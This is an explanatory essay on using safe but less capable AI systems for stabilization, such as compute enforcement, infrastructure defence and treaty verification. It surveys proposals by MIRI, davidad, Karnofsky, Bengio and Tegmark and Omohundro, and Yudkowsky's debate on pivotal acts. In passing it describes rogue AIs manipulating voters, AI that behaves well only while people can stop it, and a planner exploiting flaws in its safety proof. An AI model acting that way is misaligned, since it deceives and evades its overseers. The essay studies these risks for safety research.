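# Using a safe but less capable AI system for stabilization instead of market competition

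## What does it mean to use a safe AI for stabilization instead of the market?

Some AI safety researchers have argued that a safe system could be valuable even if it cannot compete commercially. A government or coalition of governments would run it as a *stabilizing system*, which would help enforce limits on dangerous AI, defend infrastructure, or verify compliance with agreements. Nobody would have to buy it. This idea addresses a problem that remains even when technical safety research succeeds. Suppose a laboratory finds a method that reliably keeps an AI system within its operators' intentions, but the resulting system is slower than its rivals, handles fewer kinds of work, or costs more to run. Customers choose the rivals, other developers ignore the method, and unsafe systems continue to spread.

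### The safety cost

The *safety cost* is the performance, speed or money that developers give up to make an AI system safe. Much of the literature calls it the alignment tax or safety tax. For example, a model might solve 80 out of 100 programming problems at one dollar a problem, but only 70 after safety training. If it gets back to 80 by trying every problem twice and keeping the better answer, each problem costs two dollars and the safety cost is 100%. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, proposed converting lost performance into the extra processing needed to restore it in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He also counts the expense of developing the safety training and the delay before release. Turning the raw version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, into an aligned product took about nine months, and Leike put the figure for later models at about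 three.

Measurements of how much capability a model loses to safety training vary widely. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to respond safely to harmful requests, using three published collections of example answers. Its average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, 21.1% or 40.7%, depending on the collection. When the model rephrased the examples in its own words before learning from them, accuracy was between 42.3% and 48.7%, with nearly the same safety scores. So a good part of the loss came from the training method, at least in this one model, which is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

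Safety training can also make a model's answers less useful when it doesn't refuse. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared safety-trained models from four families with versions of the same models that had the refusal behaviour removed. They use "safety cost" in a narrow sense, to mean the share of harmless requests on which an AI judge finds the stripped version's answer more helpful. Refusals explained only part of the difference, and very little of it on two of the three sets of requests, where the safety-trained models complied but gave less detail and fewer usable steps. The requests sounded dangerous but were harmless, so the effect would probably be smaller in everyday work.

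Safety training also does not have to make a model less capable. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the original model, so the tax is zero when performance does not drop. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises. Leike describes a case where the tax was negative: people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions over those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. If every safety method had this effect, the market would spread safe systems without intervention. But all these results concern language models that answer requests from users. A system that a government trusts to control a power grid would need much stronger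 assurance of safety, and we can infer little from these results about how large the tax would be in that case.

### Two routes to impact

On the *market route*, a safe system reduces danger because people adopt it. An Effective Altruism Forum entry on the *alignment tax*, which is what developers give up to make a system aligned, credits Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with it. One is to get developers to accept the tax, for instance through persuasion or coordination, and the other is to reduce it. Work on the market route mostly tries to reduce it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's existing training data and needs no new algorithm. It recommends this simplicity because developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are cheap and easy to fit in.

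Leike thought that even a 10% loss in performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption than either. He adds that the products differed in other ways, so the example is suggestive at most.

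On the *stabilization route*, a public body pays for the system and uses it for a few tasks that change what everyone else can do. An inspectorate that examines twenty data centres a year does not lose customers if its system needs ten times as much processing per examination as a commercial one. Leike made a similar calculation for AI systems that do safety research. If processing for that research would normally come to 1% of the cost of developing a new model, and safety adds 1,000% to that expense, the total rises to 11%, which a developer could still afford. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could be acceptable, depending on the amount of work. The comparison with enforcement or defence is imperfect because research has no opponent, while a defender that needs ten times the processing may face an attacker that does not.

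Another proposal stays partly inside the market. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a 2026 forum post, suggests reserving expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If one action in a thousand costs a hundred times as much as usual, the total bill rises by only about 10%. Leike feared that a seller could not survive a disadvantage of that size, so the arrangement might still need a rule binding all sellers. For a public body, the extra 10% would be a minor expense. In either case, someone has to recognise the dangerous actions beforehand.

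Stabilization and market competition can overlap in practice. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, hopes that safe actors will unite until they outnumber the unsafe ones and can slow or stop them through standards and monitoring. A company that sells safe systems could belong to such a group, and its revenue would help. The stabilization route differs from the market route because its success does not depend on those sales.

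### What the system would stabilize

Most proposals aim to get through what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, called the *acute risk period* (MIRI 2017), when some actor could cause a global catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. To reach one, people would need a stable period to work out what they want, and before that somebody would have to end the acute risk, probably with the help of technology that does not yet exist. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology in time was an AI system built for a small set of science and engineering tasks, with only the capabilities those tasks require, since every further capability would make it harder to align. Some versions of this plan rely on a single decisive step, or *pivotal act*, but the tasks below are mostly continuing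 work for public institutions.

Descriptions of that work also use three other terms. *Compute* means the specialised chips used to train or run AI and the processing done on them, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, so outsiders can look for the chips. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. Once others have copies, the developer can't reliably withdraw them.

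*Enforcing limits* might mean checking that nobody uses more than a certain amount of compute for a training run without a government licence. The government's stabilizing system could compare chip sales, electricity use and data-centre records, find a warehouse drawing far more power than its declared business explains, and alert inspectors, who would visit the site. The system would have to detect what people are hiding, and they may use AI to falsify the records. But it would not have to overcome the forbidden model, because the aim is to find the warehouse before training finishes. Shutting down a dangerous model that is already running would be much harder.

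*Defending infrastructure* pits the system more directly against stronger AI. For example, an electricity operator's control software might contain a flaw that would let an intruder open circuit breakers. The stabilizing system has to find and repair the flaw before an attacker's more capable model exploits it, or else limit the damage once the intruder is inside. The *capability gap* matters immediately here. This is how far the safe system trails the strongest unsafe system on the task at hand. The defender has some advantages, since it can read the source code, test repairs in private and disconnect equipment.

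An AI system used for *verifying agreements* mainly needs to be trusted by both sides. For example, two rival states might promise not to train models above an agreed size, but refuse to let each other's inspectors read their secret files. They could instead place a system that both have examined inside a sealed facility, where it reads a state's files and reports only whether that state has kept to the limit. The operators then erase its memory. The system could have quite modest general ability, provided that neither side can corrupt it and both accept its report. If the agreement also required it to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, it would have to evaluate something more capable than itself, and the ability to check a size limit would not prepare it for that.

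### Four meanings of "less capable"

People who call a safe system less capable may mean different things, some of which are a bigger problem for stabilization than others. In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), the AI strategy researcher Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes performance, cost, and date. A system competes on performance if it does the relevant tasks well, on cost if it is cheap to build or run, and on date if it arrives early enough. How well a system competes can also depend on the contest. Kokotajlo suspected that an AI trained to avoid having large effects on the world would be a poor adviser to leaders in a struggle for power, but might compete well in a gradually growing economy.

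A system with *lower general ability* is worse at most tasks. This is the most serious weakness in an open contest with a stronger AI. Extra money may not fix it, because running a model many times helps only if at least one attempt is good and there is a way to identify it.

A system can also be less capable because it has a *narrower scope*. A program that only checks chip records would be much less capable than a frontier model overall, but it might be just as good at checking chip records. Buyers who want one assistant for everything would not choose it, but an inspectorate might prefer it because it has fewer abilities that somebody could misuse.

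*Slower or costlier operation* means that the system needs more time or computation to reach the same answer. A treaty inspector can wait overnight for an answer, but an hour may be too long during a live attack on a power grid. If the work divides easily, a defender with public money could shorten the wait by running many copies at once.

*Later arrival* can outweigh every other advantage. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first AI past some threshold improves so fast that its owner gains control over everyone else. In that world, a rival system that is twice as capable and half the price but takes 100 days longer to build loses. MIRI's plan avoids this problem by assuming that the careful project already has a technological lead large enough to spend time on safety, so its minimal system would have few capabilities but would not arrive late. A plan that relies on a system that is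 both less capable and later needs another way to gain the extra time.

### Three meanings of "safe"

A system is safe *as proven* when someone has shown mathematically that its actions stay within a stated specification. Ideally the proof comes as a *proof certificate*, which a small, trusted program can check, so that nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. The proof doesn't show that the specification itself is right. If engineers prove that a controller never exceeds a voltage limit but set the limit too high, the equipment can still burn out even though the proof is valid.

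A system is safe *as tested* when it has behaved well in trials. Nearly all current evidence about the safety of language models is of this kind, and the results depend heavily on the choice of trials. One of the models that Xie and colleagues trained gave safe responses 98.4% of the time, averaged over three sets of harmful requests and attempts to trick the model. On a fourth set, which a different program scored, it produced harmful text in 40% of cases. A government cannot tell from either figure how the model would behave in situations outside all four sets. If the system guards infrastructure, opponents will search for such situations.

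Finally, a system may be safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried to or a thief stole it. In the 2024 essay *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt points out that technologies without much power need little safety work, and he expects the required effort to peak at middling levels of capability. But a stabilizing system has to be strong enough to be useful. In *AI for AI Safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly improve humanity's defences but cannot yet, given the precautions in place, disempower humanity. Because this definition depends on the precautions, a system might be safe in one well-guarded building and dangerous outside it.

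### What the stabilization route requires

The stabilization route requires a system capable enough to do its particular task despite whatever opposition that task involves. It also requires an owner who is able to look after the system and willing to pay for it even though it may never earn anything. MIRI listed strong operational security, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good among the qualities such a project needs, and in 2017 it believed that no existing project had all the qualities on its list.

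Rivals have to accept the system, or at least not sabotage it. A state that suspects an inspection system of spying for its adversary can hide its data centres, speed up its own programme or attack the system. The system also needs legitimacy among companies and citizens, because its limits would bind them even though they had no part in the bargain between states. They would need a reason to accept the operator's authority and a way to get the system's mistakes corrected.

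The last condition is that the system must be ready in time. Leike noted that performance matters less outside the market, but delay matters just as much. If safety work falls behind, people have to slow or pause AI development, which he considered a very difficult coordination problem. Carlsmith doubts that the world can count on reaching his sweet spot, and especially that it would last long. If a stabilizing system is ready only after dangerous open-weight models have spread, it would have to defend against them, because limiting new training runs doesn't affect copies people already have.

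## Who has proposed this, and what would the system do?

The main versions of this idea appeared between 2017 and 2023 and differ on how the danger would end. MIRI and the researcher David Dalrymple imagined one carefully built system taking a decisive step on everyone's behalf. Holden Karnofsky and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted many safe systems to restrain dangerous ones. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro hoped to build limits into the machines themselves. None of them proposed a system weak at its own task, and Bengio wanted one stronger than anything it would face.

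### One decisive task

MIRI (2017) expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period. A small start-up or a large multinational collaboration might build it. The project would then use its AGI to develop another technology, which MIRI did not name. The harder problem of aligning fully autonomous AI systems could wait for the stable period afterwards.

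MIRI wanted the engineers to understand the system's internals well enough to explain which problem each part was working on, and to make only changes that kept such an explanation possible. It thought developers could not align most kinds of AGI afterwards without delays of several years, so they would have to choose a suitable design early.

MIRI called this system a "minimal aligned AGI". A follow-up note, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, says that developers should do as much safety work as they can and leave out every capability the task does not need, correcting readers who thought the term meant an AGI with minimal alignment. It adds that the system should fail safely even if it turns out much smarter than its developers intended. In the discussion below the note, a reader asked whether a developer could leave one safety problem unsolved and run the system on too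 little hardware for the problem to appear. The reply was that a project relying heavily on this is probably in a very bad state already, and that a more promising system would not even search for solutions to problems its operators don't want solved. The same discussion explains that MIRI's term "trustworthy command" means that everyone in charge understands the danger and that non-technical managers can't prevent the technical leaders from deleting the code or abandoning the project.

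MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed heavily to Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Its entry *Task-directed AGI* defines such a system as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. The alternative is a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals by itself. A task-directed AGI can stop and ask when an order is ambiguous, and its work ends when the job is done. Its users also have less to explain, because telling a machine how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard but probably easier than giving it a complete account of what people value. The entry describes the gain as only a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that the temptation to misuse such a powerful tool lasts as long as the users control it.

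In the discussion below the entry, Paul Christiano objected that such a system would be at a big disadvantage because it needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision. If that person consults other AI systems first, those systems need decisions from people too, and the amount of human work could grow exponentially. He preferred an AI that predicts what its users would say and asks them only occasionally. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make those predictions reliable enough. He thought it was plausibly much easier to teach a system to avoid unnecessary side effects and report the large ones. If Christiano is right, the operators of a task-directed system lose time at every decision. That delay would be acceptable in a research laboratory but perhaps not against a fast-moving opponent.

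Arbital's *Pivotal act* lists several things the system could do. One is to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they do a year's thinking about alignment in less than an hour. Another is to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. The entry reserves the term "pivotal act" for actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer does not qualify, and even a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is a borderline case. Patching software or inspecting data centres would hardly count by this standard. The definition is this strict mainly to stop researchers from calling any loosely relevant work decisive, and a measure that doesn't meet it could still provide years of extra time.

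### A stopgap that a coalition could accept

Dalrymple, who publishes as "davidad", wanted the decisive step to come from a coalition. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he published in December 2022, gives a first answer to the question of which AI system would best help people "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. His general outlook, which he calls neorealism, includes the pessimistic assumption that if several possible behaviours would score equally well in training, developers should expect to get the most dangerous one. A good test record would then give little reassurance, so he looked for mathematical guarantees.

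Neorealism also includes a test for AI strategies. A strategy passes if a large enough coalition of the people who make the important decisions about AI would strongly prefer it to the default, each by their own standards, provided they were well informed. Davidad was optimistic that negotiators could adopt such strategies "even if they do not strictly meet traditional standards of 'competitiveness'", because every member of the coalition would be better off. The head of an AI company might accept slower systems and smaller profits if the alternative carried a serious chance of losing everything, particularly if rivals did the same. He thought a strategy that failed the test would need unrealistic political victories.

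But the test assumes that decision-makers are well informed, which negotiators would have to bring about. Decision-makers disagree widely about how great the danger is, and a strategy they would all prefer if well informed may have few supporters today. The coalition also needs only about a weighted majority, so its members would still have to deal with whoever stayed outside.

In rough outline, the proposed system would use AI programs to help scientists write a formal model of the world, which people would review piece by piece, as engineers review code. Other programs would help representatives of the interested parties express what they want in the terms of that model. A planner would then search for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a checker would try to prove that the policy stays within the agreed limits. Nobody knows all the probabilities, so the proof would have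 to hold across a range of models, including the one in which the policy does worst. An algorithm would propose a compromise between the parties, who would compare it with what they expect to happen otherwise and vote on whether to deploy it.

The parties would mostly specify harms to avoid, perhaps with a few limited benefits such as clean water, so they would not need to agree on what a good future looks like. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, repeats his example that you can protect someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music.

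For davidad, this would be a stopgap to prevent catastrophe while people work on more ambitious kinds of alignment. The founding coalition would set a time limit for the system's top-level policy, possibly decades, and that policy would delegate detailed work to subordinate systems with much shorter limits. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week for the top level and a minute for the subordinates. They also report that davidad was optimistic about finding limits that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until a better solution was available. They thought relying on a partial list of harms for decades could be risky, because the system would have so much influence in the meantime.

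The system would be temporary but extremely powerful. Davidad allowed for an initial period in which it builds "planetary-scale infrastructure", and Kolly and Segerie mentioned nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot as means the parties might choose. They expected the programs that write the world model to be close to AGI. Because the method is slow and expensive, they thought the major laboratories would first have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and that the plan could fail quickly if they did not all agree. The plan therefore avoids commercial competition only if the main competitors agree to pause before the safe system exists. The parties would also have to decide who gets a say, such as countries, companies, religions or future generations, and how much weight each has.

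Davidad argued that if one of his technical assumptions was false, the developers would find out before deployment, and the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is plausible if the checker fails to find a proof. It is less convincing if the world model omits a danger nobody has thought of, because the proof might then succeed anyway. Kolly and Segerie concede that covering a range of models does not solve this problem. A commenter on davidad's post added that finding a policy with such a proof is essentially the same as building and aligning an AGI, and that a program capable of finding one would tend to exploit any flaws in the theorem.

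*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Tegmark and the computer scientist Omohundro, also relies on proof but applies it to the machines on which AI runs. Powerful AI would write software together with a proof that the software obeys rules that people chose. A much simpler program would check the proof, and secure hardware would run only software that passed. The danger would end once all hardware capable of running dangerous AI worked this way. The safe system would not have to overpower an unsafe one, but manufacturers and governments would have to replace or control a great many chips, and somebody would have to write rules that actually prevent catastrophe.

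### Many safe systems holding dangerous ones in check

Karnofsky started with what he calls the deployment problem. A company close to building extremely powerful AI might cause a catastrophe by hurrying, but if it waits, a less careful company might get there first. He compared this to a race through a minefield in which a single explosion endangers all the runners. A company with a safe system still has to decide what to do about the others. He thought the situation would be nerve-racking even if safety took only about 10% more effort, because so many developers might not make that extra effort.

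He also doubted that commercial pressure would produce the right kind of safety. A company can train an AI until it behaves well enough to sell, but the training may have taught it to behave only while people can still stop it. Checking for this would require methods that ordinary customers have no reason to pay for, such as examining the system's internal workings or having other AI systems look for signs of deception.

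Karnofsky wanted cautious companies and governments to be able to contain incautious ones at any given time, either by preventing the deployment of misaligned AI or by stopping it from causing a catastrophe. Safe AI could help them find and repair security holes and produce convincing demonstrations of danger. If two AI projects made a deal, each might use its own AI to monitor the other, preferably a system that reports only the relevant information. Governments could use AI to look for dangerous projects abroad and even interfere with them. As a precedent, Karnofsky cited the United States, which watches for foreign nuclear weapons programmes without permission and might respond with anything from sanctions to cyberattacks or military force. He thought reliable monitoring could remove most of the threat and partial monitoring could gain time.

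Karnofsky also expected the widespread use of safe systems to help. A misaligned AI would find fewer security holes if others had already repaired them, and it would have more trouble making money or gaining allies. But he made this argument about safe systems roughly as powerful as the dangerous ones, so it gives no reason to think that much weaker systems would be enough, however many there were.

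Bengio (2023), who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, went further in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. He wanted defensive AI systems that surpass "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not anyone intended it. Rogue AIs might coordinate millions of computer viruses, manipulate voters through social media or help somebody make a biological weapon. He thought it logical to meet an opponent smarter than humans with help that is also smarter than humans. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he called these defensive systems a plan B in case regulation fails.

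A network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies would build these systems. Governments would provide most of their funding, and the laboratories' rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computing resources. Bengio wanted several laboratories so that if democracy collapsed in one member country, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have systems of comparable strength.

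Bengio chose non-profits for a commercial reason. An AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, and a company trying to dominate the market would be reluctant to accept that limit. A publicly funded laboratory could accept the loss of revenue, though Bengio did not say that it could also accept weaker defences. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build AI with a guarantee of safety.

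The laboratories would keep many of their results secret. Bengio expected the designers of rogue AIs to work from the latest published research, so unpublished advances would give the defenders a lead. This could work against a criminal group with a modest budget, but it would not help much if the rogue AI came from a leading company with its own unpublished methods, or if someone stole the defensive system.

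### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Task | Owner | Capability required | Reliance on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 | Develop technology that ends the acute risk period | One secure project with a technological lead | AGI, with only the abilities the task needs | Low, if the lead is large enough |
| davidad, 2022 | Carry out a proven plan to prevent catastrophe for a limited time | A coalition of decision-makers | Close to AGI | High, both to pause rival work and to choose the plan |
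| Karnofsky, 2022 | Repair security holes, monitor AI projects, help stop dangerous ones | Cautious companies and governments | Roughly equal to dangerous systems | Moderate, with coercion as a last resort |
| Bengio, 2023 | Counter rogue AIs | Independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies | Greater than that of rogue AIs | High among members, lower towards outsiders |
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | Write software with proofs that hardware can check | Developers, under rules for hardware | High for finding proofs, low for checking them | High among chip makers and governments |

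These authors give only limited support for a less capable stabilizing system. MIRI's system has a narrow scope, and davidad's is slow and expensive to develop. Bengio would give up commercially valuable abilities, but his system must still be superior to an attacker. Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to relying on a weak system, since a simple program can check a proof, but a powerful AI still has to find it. All of them offer reasons why a useful system might be unprofitable. Showing that it could also be less capable than the strongest unsafe system at its task requires a separate argument.

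The proposals also replace a commercial advantage with others that may be just as hard to get. MIRI's project needs a technological lead but no treaty. Davidad's coalition could do without that lead if the other laboratories paused. Karnofsky's cautious actors can tolerate some holdouts as long as they remain strong enough to contain them.

### What the authors have changed

In March 2024, Davidad added a note to his original post describing it as an early draft that his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme, had largely made obsolete. He still considered the new programme an open agency architecture, the general approach behind his original design. Bengio has stayed with non-profit development and founded a laboratory called LawZero in 2025.

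MIRI has moved further. In 2021 and 2022 it supported the research it had begun in 2017 only on a smaller scale, and spent part of its time looking for more promising plans. It had lost confidence in its own research, but that alone did not mean it had withdrawn the argument for a minimal system. But by 2024 MIRI was trying to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development altogether, which would not depend on anyone building an aligned AGI first.

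Karnofsky now puts more weight on what a company can do inside the market. He joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, and in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview from July of that year, he rejected the view that AI companies are racing only because they can't coordinate. In 2022 he had described two companies that would both love to slow down and might make a deal. In the interview he emphasised that many developers don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He favoured cheap safety measures that competitors might copy, and trying out policies that regulators could later impose. His wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in a company that depends on this approach. Even so, he said he saw no way to make the risk low without government policy,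 and that high assurance would require rules binding every developer.

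## Is any system both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to matter?

Most of the systems in these proposals are very capable, and Yudkowsky argues that they have to be. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he claims that no AI is both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to end the danger from other AI. If he is right, any stabilizing system will be able to cause a catastrophe, and only good design will prevent one.

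### The case against weak systems

The argument is about *pivotal acts*, which are single actions, usually by one AI project, that end the acute risk period. Arbital illustrates the idea with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligent AI systems, red for good ones and black for catastrophic ones. A dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up. Changing the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Making the dealer 1% slower would not be, and neither would raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though that would be very welcome.

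Yudkowsky thought that one developer's restraint would achieve little. He expected that within two years of the first project becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it too, and that better chips and algorithms would then bring the ability to ever weaker groups. Somebody therefore has to stop all of them. His case against using a weak AI for this has two premises:

1. An AI that is too weak to be dangerous cannot stop everyone else from building dangerous AI.
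2. If such a weak AI could do the job, people could already do it without the AI.

Yudkowsky concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts". He calls an AI *passively safe* if it is harmless because it can't do much. A sponge is passively safe, he says, but building one does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. Facebook AI Research is his usual example of a careless laboratory.

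People can't shut down every dangerous project today, because the owners would resist and are roughly as capable as anyone trying to stop them. An AI limited to what people can do would meet the same resistance. To overcome it, an AI would have to do things its operators couldn't work out for themselves, and Yudkowsky thinks any AI that can do this is dangerous. He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the conditions that prevent a meltdown.

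Yudkowsky's example of a sufficient act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train AI, with microscopic machines that hunt them down all over the world. He doesn't recommend this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required, and he expected every real option to be politically unacceptable too. MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin* makes the same argument but uses the term "pivotal use" instead of "pivotal act".

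Yudkowsky's standard of safety is not especially strict. He would accept a powerful AI that completed such a task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he rules out getting even that much safety from weakness alone.

Arbital describes a safe system that seems useless. Its operators seal it off so that it can only try to prove theorems they chose in advance. A program checks each proof and then deletes it, so the operators learn only that a theorem is provable. Nobody has found a way to save the world with this information, although Arbital notes that a reader might still think of one. *AGI Ruin* goes further and says there is no reason why a pivotal weak act should exist. But a small community's failure to find one is only moderate evidence that none exists, particularly if its members were mostly looking for a single decisive action.

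### Could people already do it without AI?

A weak AI may make a large practical difference even if it does nothing that people can't do in principle. Suppose an auditor needs one working day to trace an AI chip from the factory to its present owner, and a government wants to trace ten million chips. That would take one person about 40,000 years. The government is unlikely to find 40,000 qualified auditors for a year, but an AI no smarter than one auditor could finish in weeks if it ran on enough computers.

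An AI might also get access that people can't. Rival states might let the sealed inspection system described earlier read files that they would never show to each other's inspectors. Because it can forget what it reads, the system could be useful even if it were worse than a human inspector at everything else.

So the second premise is false as a general rule. But Yudkowsky could reply that opponents benefit from cheap AI as well. A company that hides chips can use it to forge ten million invoices, and other people can probably get a weak system too. Speed and scale help the government only if tracing chips is easier than hiding them, or if the government has much more computing power. Access to secret files is harder for an opponent to match, since it comes from an agreement.

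People may also have failed to stop dangerous AI because they haven't seriously tried. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists ways to slow dangerous AI that don't need an AI system, such as reducing funding and moving researchers to less risky work. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a forum essay, argues that governments could enforce a moratorium because training AI models takes so much compute, though the work would take years. If so, AI could make enforcement cheaper or more acceptable, but governments would still have to decide to enforce anything. Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that even perfect restraint by all the powerful actors only postpones the danger, unless progress in both chips and algorithms stops completely. A delay could still be very valuable to people who need time to solve alignment.

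### Does all the power have to come from the AI?

Yudkowsky is right that it takes a lot of power to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, but it doesn't follow that the AI has to supply that power. A laboratory acting alone has no right to enter a competitor's building, so its AI must find some way to overcome the competitor. A government has courts, police and inspectors, and it may have allies that control the supply of chips. If a weak system finds a suspicious warehouse in the electricity records, an official can get a warrant and technicians can disconnect the building.

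The first premise is therefore strongest when applied to a lone laboratory without legal authority or allies. It still applies to a government to some extent, because a government's legal authority ends at its border and a warrant won't close a data centre in a hostile state with nuclear weapons. Inspection also gets harder over time if Yudkowsky is right that developers will need less and less compute to build dangerous AI. A system that can find a warehouse full of chips may miss a project that fits into an ordinary office.

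### Many actors and many steps

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, accepts that no weak act by a single actor would be enough, and concludes that nobody should try to do the whole job alone. He had argued in an earlier essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, that planning to do so harms the institutions that adopt the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he distinguishes a *pivotal outcome*, a change that puts humanity on a safe path, from a *pivotal process*, a series of steps by many institutions that leads to it.

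Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution built this system and imposed it on everyone else. In a pivotal process, some states and companies might design the devices while others install them under their own laws. Critch thinks this would be safer because the world changes gradually and no single laboratory causes panic. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult, and he asks the reader to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would work.

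Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these things are. Another commenter asked what would happen if a system in the United States believed it had found a rogue AI in China or Russia. Even a false alarm might look like an attack.

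These questions are a serious problem for the immune system, which needs nearly universal surveillance and a weapon. Dividing the work among many institutions can reduce how much power any one AI needs, though it does not reduce the total amount of monitoring or force. One country can license its data centres, another can restrict exports of the machines that make chips, and a jointly run system can compare the records. Each government already has the authority for its own part, so none of them needs an AI that could defeat the others, but the arrangement is weak against a country that does not take part.

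### Lowering the risk by degrees

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano rejects the search for a single decisive act and argues that aligned AI can reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive. It can speed up alignment research, produce convincing demonstrations of the risk, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities, such as ways to make money, that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

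Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year. Over five years, the total risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If a stabilizing system halves the annual risk to 5%, the five-year risk falls to about 23%. Arbital's definition might not count this reduction as pivotal, but the benefit would be large. Over thirty years, however, the total risk would still be about 79%. A fixed reduction in annual risk gives people more time, which they need to use to reduce the risk further.

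Christiano's view only partly supports using weak systems, because he wants aligned AI that can compete. In his preferred future, it runs factories, writes software and manages militaries about as well as unaligned AI would. People could then hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. A far weaker system would use up fewer opportunities and be less useful in a conflict. Even an equally capable system might not be enough if attacking is much easier than defending. Christiano expects strong international agreements, possibly including a world government, to become necessary eventually, but he thinks they are more likely to come from gradual political change than from an AI laboratory taking over.

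A central disagreement is how suddenly AI will improve. If capabilities rise gradually, the world will contain many slightly weaker systems by the time a very dangerous one appears, and each earlier improvement in security or law will make it harder for that system to do harm. If one AI can go from ordinary to overwhelming in days, most of those improvements will not matter. Someone would have to stop it beforehand or already have a system able to defeat it.

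### Gentler acts and failed attempts

Several people have looked for less destructive pivotal acts. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested using AGI to make fast-running software copies of the best human thinkers. Thousands of copies could monitor AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would destroy much less than burning every GPU, but an AI would need to be very capable to copy human brains into software.

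*We should think about the pivotal act again* discusses a later idea attributed to Yudkowsky, subtly altering all GPUs so that nobody can train AI on them. It raises the question of what would stop people from building new ones, and criticizes such plans for focusing too much on hardware and too little on people and power structures. Unless the AI policed chip factories indefinitely, governments would need to make and enforce rules.

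A weak system may also try to do a forceful job and fail. Yudkowsky points out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people will notice. If a government tries to disable a rival's data centres and gets only half of them, it has revealed its intentions, and the rival can hide its remaining chips, speed up its own programme or retaliate. A failed inspection at home does much less harm, since the inspectors can go back with a better warrant. Weak systems are therefore better suited to work in which mistakes do little harm and the people affected have agreed to the rules.

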